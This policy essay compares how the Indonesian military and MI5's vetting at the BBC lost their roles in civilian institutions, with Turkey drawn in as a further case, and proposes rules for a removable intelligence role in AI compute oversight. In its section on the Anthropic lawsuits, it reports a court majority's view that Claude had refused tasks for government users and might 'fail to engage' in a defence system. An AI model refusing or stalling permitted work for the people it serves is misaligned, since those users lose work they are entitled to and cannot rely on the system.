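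The government's explanatory notes say that terrorism and cyber warfare have made defence more complex and that some ministries need soldiers' special skills. This argument is reasonable for the disaster and maritime agencies but much weaker for the Attorney General's Office, which prosecutes crimes. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia Proposed Military Law Amendments Threaten Rights* (2025) warned that the revision would weaken legal checks on abusive officials.

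Opponents of the list of civilian posts open to serving soldiers have petitioned the Constitutional Court. In November 2025, petitioners argued that the list gives soldiers too much authority and endangers people in Papua, a region with a long separatist conflict (Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Debating Civilian Positions Eligible for TNI Personnel* (2025)). Four students filed another petition in 2026, complaining that serving soldiers can take civilian jobs without resigning (Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Putusan Nomor 211/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026)). Parliament had moved the list to the article's first paragraph, but the students challenged the second, which now applies to soldiers who have resigned or retired.

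The 2004 limits lasted just over 20 years, but much of the reform survives. Officers still have no reserved seats in parliament, and most civilian institutions remain closed to them unless they leave the army. The constitution now requires voters to elect every member of the House, so restoring the military's seats would take a constitutional amendment. The list of institutions open to serving officers, however, was part of an ordinary law, and a friendly majority lengthened it within days of the commission's approval.

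### MI5 and the BBC

MI5 influenced appointments at the BBC without posting its own officers there. A BBC official sent it candidates' names and received its advice. Reynolds, the first journalist to see all the BBC's records of this system, reports in *The vetting files* that they show informal meetings from 1933 and a formal agreement in 1935 to check nearly all new staff. The BBC had publicly dated the system to 1937. No statute required any of this, and the BBC promised to keep it secret.

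After a selection board had chosen a candidate and one or two alternatives, the BBC said only that it had to complete some "formalities". MI5 then put anyone it had doubts about into one of three categories. In category C cases, it left the decision to the BBC. In category B cases, it advised against employment unless other considerations mattered more. In category A cases, where MI5 thought the candidate might use broadcasts for subversion, the BBC's rule was not to employ them. MI5's role was therefore formally advisory, but in the most serious cases it came close to making the final decision.

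Some managers resisted. Hollingsworth's *MI5 and the BBC* describes how the producer Tony Garnett wanted to hire the director Roland Joffé in 1977 and learned that he lacked security clearance. Garnett threatened to resign and go public, and the BBC hired Joffé. But candidates did not know about the checks, so those without a producer willing to fight for them had no way to object.

The BBC was often keener on vetting than MI5 was. In the 1960s MI5 worried that it was exceeding its instructions and wanted to vet applicants for fewer jobs, but the BBC's director general, Hugh Greene, argued for more vetting. They eventually removed 528 staff from the vetting system, including 81 in make-up and wardrobe. In 1979 a senior BBC official, Hugh Pierce, pointed out that vetting had excluded only 22 people out of thousands over two years. He recommended ending most of it, but his superiors did not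 follow his advice.

MI5 cared more about keeping the vetting secret than about the number of checks. The Washington Times (2006) quotes a March 1985 BBC memo that blames MI5 for imposing "secrecy of the complete vetting operation". According to the same article, vetting covered 5,728 jobs in 1983. An internal review that year cut the total to 3,705.

The Observer newspaper revealed the vetting system on 18 August 1985. In October the BBC announced that it would vet only a few senior people, those who would run broadcasting in wartime, and World Service staff at risk from foreign intelligence services. This left 2,193 jobs subject to vetting, 1,400 in the domestic services and 793 in the World Service. Hollingsworth gives a figure of about 120, but Reynolds's numbers come from the BBC's files and are more reliable. The exposure removed about 1,500 jobs from vetting, fewer than the quiet review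 of 1983 had, but more importantly, it made the old denials impossible.

Some managers still wanted to check correspondents, who did not fit the new categories. The BBC put them on the list of people with access to restricted government information, although they had no such access. Ministers meanwhile assured Parliament that the number of posts was at the "necessary minimum" and that no outside agency had a right of veto (Hansard (1985)), and repeated this almost word for word in 1989 (Hansard (1989)). The claim about the veto was formally correct, but it gave little idea of what had happened in category A cases.

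Most of the remaining vetting ended in 1990, after Parliament gave MI5 a statutory basis for the first time. The BBC kept vetting people with secret information or wartime duties, and the wartime system closed two years later. The BBC will not say whether it vets anyone today. Reynolds notes that anyone still being checked would know about it.

The BBC also destroyed its files on individuals. Staff had begun shredding them by April 1986, and when Isabel Hilton, a journalist whom the BBC had turned down in 1976, asked for hers, she was told that it no longer existed. The London Review of Books' *Stuck on the Flypaper* reports that the last liaison officer, Michael Hodder, received an order in 1994 to "shred it all". He shredded MI5's material on staff but, according to Reynolds, sent the files on how the system worked to the archives instead. Without those files, nobody could have checked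 the BBC's account of what it had stopped.

### The withdrawals compared

| | Turkey | Indonesia | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered withdrawal | EU deadline and the ruling party's own interest | Suharto's fall | Press exposure, after earlier internal cuts |
| Legal authority ended | For the reserved posts, but not for the commanders' seats on the Council | In parliament; only partly elsewhere | There was no statute to repeal; most vetting ended by 1990 |
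| Staff left | From the boards and the head of the secretariat | From parliament and many civilian posts, but not from the listed institutions | MI5 had no staff there |
| Access to information ended | For the secretariat; the intelligence service later gained similar access | Not in the listed institutions | For most jobs, though MI5 may have kept its own files |
| Civilian body could work alone | Yes for the boards; unclear for the secretariat | Yes in most fields, but doubtful in the defence ministry | Yes, because most vetting was unnecessary |

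The changes came quickly once the pressure was strong enough. Turkey's main law took weeks, and the BBC announced its new policy two months after the Observer's article. Pierce had made much the same case for change six years before the BBC acted. His argument was sound, but he had no way to penalize his superiors for ignoring it. In each country, the decisive pressure came from outside both the security agency and the civilian body.

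### What a technical regulator can learn

A sceptic could object that these cases are a poor guide to AI compute. Generals sat on Turkish and Indonesian civilian bodies because the army had political power, whereas the NSA tests AI models because of its technical skill. Voters who have lived under military rule have a strong reason to want officers out, but few people will protest over who reads a data centre's customer list. The EU could also offer Turkey membership, while no outside body can offer a government a comparable reward for reforming its oversight of chips.

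The objection is strongest on the fourth test. A university board can work without a general, and the BBC could choose make-up artists without MI5, so neither had to replace a scarce skill. A ministry that inspects data centres with borrowed engineers would have to replace their expertise, which would make withdrawal harder than it was in these cases. The American transfer of computer security standards is a better guide to replacing scarce skills.

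But the objection does not invalidate the BBC case. Britain was a settled democracy, and a personnel office ran vetting as an administrative routine for 50 years. The case shows that a civilian institution can become attached to a security agency's help and defend it even when the agency wants to do less. The same could happen at an AI regulator whose managers fear being blamed for missing a front company. Ending the agency's role would then require persuading the regulator as well.

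The exceptions also expanded for reasons unrelated to military rule. BBC managers used a category meant for people who held government secrets to cover correspondents who held none, and Indonesia's exception for cryptography grew to include cyber security. An exception that let intelligence officers help an AI regulator with "cyber" matters could expand in the same way, since almost everything in a data centre involves a computer network.

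The Indonesian defence ministry shows that appointing a civilian leader may not be enough. A compute regulator with a civilian director and mostly seconded technical staff would look civilian on an organisation chart, but the director would have little basis for rejecting the staff's advice. The number of officers below the director would be a better indication of civilian control than the director's background. Outsiders can check that number if appointments are public, as Indonesia's old resign-or-retire rule shows. Where there is no public register, as with China's police posts in internet companies, officers could return without outsiders noticing.

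## Rules that make a security role removable

A legislature has the most freedom to limit a security agency's role before the role begins, when the agency has no staff in place and no files that anyone else needs. Nine design choices affect how easily a government can end the role later. The evidence for most of them comes from a few cases, and officials can find ways around all of them, so the exact wording of each rule matters.

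### End dates that cover the whole task

A strong sunset clause ends a role after perhaps three years unless both chambers renew it by recorded vote in a standalone bill. The recorded vote shows the public who voted to keep the role. Requiring a separate bill stops party leaders from attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, though a later Congress could override that requirement. The lapses of Sections 215 and 702 show that end dates can work, though usually after several renewals.

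The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill which it sent to the full Senate in May, would limit a new NSA programme to three years. Under the programme, the NSA's AI Security Center would share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies. At least 90 days before the programme ends, the NSA would have to tell the intelligence committees whether to change, extend or terminate it. Legislators would therefore have some evidence before they voted, but it would come from the agency that runs the programme.

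An agency can evade an end date by continuing the work under another authority. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directs the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to set up threat briefings and two-way information exchanges with AI companies, but sets no end date for them. If the NSA's programme expired, the companies could still exchange much the same information with other intelligence officials. The end date should therefore apply to the task and to every order or agreement that supports it.

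Drafters can also put an expiry date on the wrong thing, such as oversight of an activity instead of the activity itself. Another section of the bill would require the intelligence director to report to Congress every 180 days on new uses of AI by intelligence agencies. That requirement would expire in October 2032, but the agencies could keep using AI.

Limits on a security role last longer in a statute than in a presidential memorandum. In June 2026, Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required safeguards for others. Trump's has no such framework.

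An end date creates a security risk because the role may lapse during a crisis. A wind-down period of a few months would let officers finish open cases, but a long one would remove the pressure to decide whether to renew the role.

### Civilian decisions on published terms

The second rule is that a civilian official makes every decision after hearing the security agency's advice, and records the reasons whenever they reject it. British ministers decide investment cases roughly this way. The agency can still gain control through a side agreement, as the NSA did with its 1989 memorandum on computer standards, so such agreements should have no effect until the civilian body publishes them.

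Advice also needs a deadline, or the adviser can block a decision by saying nothing. The Senate bill would require the intelligence director to send the president and the intelligence committees a risk analysis at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of AI technology. Ninety days is longer than BIS's average processing time in 2025. If officials read the provision as barring a licence until the 90 days have passed, the director could hold up a sale for months without having a vote. A better rule would let Commerce go ahead if no analysis arrived within 30 days.

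A civilian official may also reject a warning that turns out to be right. To reduce this risk, the law could let the security agency stop a shipment for ten days on its own authority. The shipment would then go ahead unless the official confirmed the stop order.

Someone must also decide which civilian body is in charge. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit group, proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure and make CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, the lead for protecting it. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* says the proposal covers chips and data centres as well as models, and that CISA already manages eight other sectors. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a turf war because every department would have to accept the choice. If departments agreed on a civilian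 lead, a departing security agency could hand its work to that body. But CISA's experience is in protecting networks, so it would still need people who can inspect chips. The designation would also bring federal threat intelligence and incident response into more companies, and the article mentions no procedure for ending that involvement.

Where several departments vote, lifting a restriction should take the same majority as imposing it. Removal from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote, so a single objection can keep a restriction in place. Equal thresholds still favour existing restrictions. If a committee of four needs three votes to impose or lift a restriction, a two-two split leaves it standing. Members could also avoid the question by never calling a vote. Having every restriction expire after two years unless three members vote to continue it would solve both problems.

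The committee could reduce the risk of lifting a restriction too soon by requiring a unanimous vote during the restriction's first year, when the evidence is fresh, and a simple majority after that.

The agency's powers also need published criteria, with a classified annex for methods and sources. A data centre's owner could then tell whether the criteria applied to the site, and a court could tell whether an official had followed them. Officials may try to move the real criteria into the annex, so the law should let the annex explain the published criteria but not add to them.

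Published limits do help people who want to avoid them. Under BIS's rule on remote access, for example, a Chinese company could stay below the limit by renting from two unrelated data centres. Inspectors should be able to investigate customers who seem to be splitting their business to stay below a limit.

### Staff, files and money

The Senate bill contains both a strict and a loose rule for intelligence staff. It would create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, with at most 25 full-time staff and an end date five years after the bill became law. It would also put a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department. The intelligence director would choose the head of that office for a three-year term and decide how many other officers it needed, after consulting the commerce secretary, who would choose only the deputy. Officers who moved there permanently would stay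 for at least two years.

The three-year term limits how long one person can run the Commerce office, but the intelligence director could keep appointing successors. The bill's timetable sets a target date of 1 January 2028 for opening the office but no date for closing it. Besides delivering warnings, the office would set up ways for Commerce's experts to share information with the intelligence agencies.

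A better rule would limit the number of officers and the length of each posting, and require the totals to be published. Agencies can evade a cap by calling people liaison officers or contractors. On the Taiwan task force, each member agency would also appoint a liaison, and it is unclear whether these would count towards the 25. The simplest fix is to count everyone with a pass to the building or an account on its computers.

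Short postings reduce a team's experience. Suppose a team has six officers who each serve two years, so three leave every year, and each replacement needs six months of training. The team loses 18 of its 72 officer-months a year, or a quarter of its capacity. With three-year postings, two would leave each year and the loss would fall to a sixth.

Civilian custody means that the civilian body keeps the master copy of every file and the keys that sign instructions to chips. Without it, a security agency can end up owning the system, as the Defense Department owns the computer system for export licences. Officers should work on the civilian body's computers, which can record every file they open. A sudden large download would then be visible, but this arrangement will not stop an agency from using its other legal powers to get the same information, and it will not prove that the agency has deleted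 a copy.

A government can also split a signing key among five officials so that any three can use it. If a security agency held one share, it could not sign or block an instruction on its own. The main security risk is that a civilian office may be easier to hack than the NSA. The NSA could test the office's defences without keeping the files.

None of this helps if the civilian body has no experts, so it needs a budget that the executive cannot easily divert. In the 1980s, NIST's small staff could not match the NSA's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding, which would help with the same problem today. But more money would not protect the centre from White House interference, and an administration could leave new posts empty. Congress should therefore set a minimum number of staff as well as provide the money.

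The Senate bill would also require the NSA's AI Security Center to make a facility for testing AI models available to outside researchers and, at cost, to other federal agencies. CAISI could use this facility while building its own. But if CAISI never built one, it would still depend on the NSA even after the NSA gave up its formal role.

Paying for two sets of experts looks wasteful while the security agency is doing the work. The government could limit the overlap to the last two years of the agency's role, which should be long enough to train people who already know the technology.

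### Reports and audits

A security agency's role should come with a yearly public report on how many of its officers took part, how many files they received and how often the civilian side rejected their advice. An auditor with access to secret material should check the figures. The federal privacy board's findings on the NSA's telephone-records programme show that outside review can weaken the case for keeping a power.

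Agencies can deliver reports late or classify them, and Congress can stop requiring them. The Senate bill would create the new intelligence office in the Commerce Department, but it would also repeal the requirement for a report on how intelligence agencies and the department work together against foreign commercial threats. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes the reports it wants to end as unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. That may be true of this report, but a report on the new office would still be needed.

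Under the bill, the NSA director would also judge whether the government's procedure for handling newly discovered software flaws works for AI. The NSA may want to keep some flaws secret for spying, so the Government Accountability Office would be a better choice.

A reporting duty works best when the agency loses something by ignoring it. The law could cut off the agency's access to new files if its report is more than 60 days late. Reports take staff time and can reveal methods, but an adversary would learn little from yearly totals.

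### Judicial review and the Anthropic cases

Judicial review lets a company ask a court to set aside a security decision. Companies have little access to it in American compute oversight, but a dispute about government purchasing shows what courts might do. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, after the company refused to drop its two limits on military use of Claude models.

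Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Seventeen days later, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Claude. The government's purchasing agency then put Anthropic back on its list of suppliers. On 27 August, Lin permanently struck down that designation and Defense Secretary Hegseth's directive that military contractors stop doing business with the company. She found that the department had violated administrative law and Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

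The law in the California case defines supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Lin held that the definition did not cover a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers instead to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Companies must challenge decisions under this law in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, that court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. It noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once.

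MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, because it thought the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views about AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

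The 2018 law normally requires the department to notify a supplier and let it respond before deciding, but Hegseth used an exception for urgent cases. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's complaint that the majority excused procedural failings because hearing the company first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If that description of the ruling is fair, the requirement to hear a company first protects it least when the official has already made up his mind.

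The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, despite the California ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win only once. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and the government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

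The two cases show that a court can cancel a measure quickly and stop officials from extending it beyond what the law allows. But Anthropic challenged only how the department had used its powers, so even if the company won both cases, the secretary could still designate another supplier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals ruling could let the government use the 2018 law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic's lawsuit may have left the department with a broader power than it clearly had before.

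Courts can also be too slow. The department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, and the appeals court ruled 206 days after Hegseth's formal decision. The deadline had probably passed by then. And a court has no practical way to give a civilian agency the engineers it lacks, so judicial review does little to help meet the fourth test of reversal.

A compute law could prevent some of these problems by defining the threat it covers, sending every challenge based on the same facts to one court, and cancelling any non-urgent decision that an official made without hearing the company. Judges would need access to secret evidence, which carries some risk of a leak. They might also suspend an order that later proves necessary, so the law should let them hold an urgent hearing within days.

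### The case for permanent roles

Defenders of permanent roles can argue that an agency will not invest in work it expects to lose. Its managers will assign their weaker engineers to it, and the good ones will look for other jobs as the end date approaches. A smuggler who knows that inspections stop in December can also hide chips until January.

The Senate bill partly addresses the first problem. Officers who joined the new Commerce office within 120 days of its creation, and agreed to stay at least two years, would receive a bonus of 10 per cent of their annual pay. Those with exceptional results could receive a second bonus of the same size after two years. On a salary of $150,000, the two bonuses would total $30,000. An agency could also guarantee officers their old jobs back and count the posting towards promotion. A bonus paid only on the last day would give them a reason to stay until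 the handover.

The risk of losing expertise when a security agency leaves is a better reason for a protected budget and early training for civilian staff than for a permanent security role. The same preparation addresses the worry that smugglers will wait for the agency to leave. They would gain nothing by waiting, because civilian staff would continue the inspections and stored AI chips lose value over time.

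These answers are much weaker for secret intelligence. Recruiting an informant in a smuggling network may take years, and no civilian regulator should try to run informants. Intelligence agencies should therefore keep a permanent right to send warnings. End dates make more sense for their roles in inspections, votes and final decisions, because civilians can learn to do that work.

### A ten-point mandate for an inspection team

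The ministry in the opening hypothetical, which borrowed six intelligence officers, could have avoided most of its problems with the following mandate.

1. The team inspects data centres above a published size, to check that owners have declared their chips and computing power correctly. It has no other task.
2. The civilian head of inspections chooses the sites and decides what to do about the findings. The officers advise. The head can lift an order by the same procedure used to impose it.
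3. The ministry publishes its criteria for choosing sites. A classified annex may describe methods and sources but may not add criteria.
4. The intelligence service lends at most six officers, for at most two years each. Liaison officers and contractors count towards the six, and the ministry publishes the number every quarter.
5. The ministry hires one civilian inspector for each officer before inspections begin. Parliament funds these posts for five years, and the ministry may not spend the money on anything else.
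6. The ministry keeps all files and signing keys. The service may request a file in writing for a named case, and must delete it within a year unless a judge allows more time.
7. Each year the ministry tells parliament how many sites the team visited, how many files the service received and how often the ministry rejected the officers' advice. The national auditor may examine everything, including the annex.
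8. An owner may challenge any order in court. The judge may see secret evidence and suspend the order while considering the case.
9. The mandate, and every agreement made under it, ends three years after the first officer starts. Parliament may extend it once, for one year, by a recorded vote on that question alone.
10. Six months before the end, the civilian inspectors take a handover test. On the last day the officers leave, the ministry closes their accounts and the auditor checks the service's records for remaining copies. Officers may return only under a new law.

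For the handover test, the auditor picks ten data centres and secretly arranges with five of the owners to submit false declarations, for example by leaving 500 chips off the list. The civilian inspectors visit all ten without help and must judge correctly whether the declaration is true for at least eight. A team that guessed at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing, while a team with a 90 per cent chance of judging each site correctly would have about a 93 per cent chance. Raising the pass mark to nine would almost eliminate passes by guessing, but it would also fail the more accurate team more than a quarter of the time.

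The exit plan needs this much detail because a law can transfer a function without settling the practical questions. The Senate bill would move the National Intelligence University to the National Defense University. The committee supports the move, but its report lists unanswered questions about money, staff and whether students can keep using their building. The report gives the intelligence director 90 days after the bill becomes law to settle them. The ministry would be wiser to settle such questions before the first officer arrives.

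If the civilian inspectors fail the test, parliament can use its one extension to give them another year of training. If they fail again, the officers still leave, and inspections may be worse until the ministry hires better people or parliament passes a new mandate. The test also doesn't measure whether the inspectors can find undeclared data centres. They would still rely on the intelligence service for tips about those, which it could keep sending after its officers had gone.
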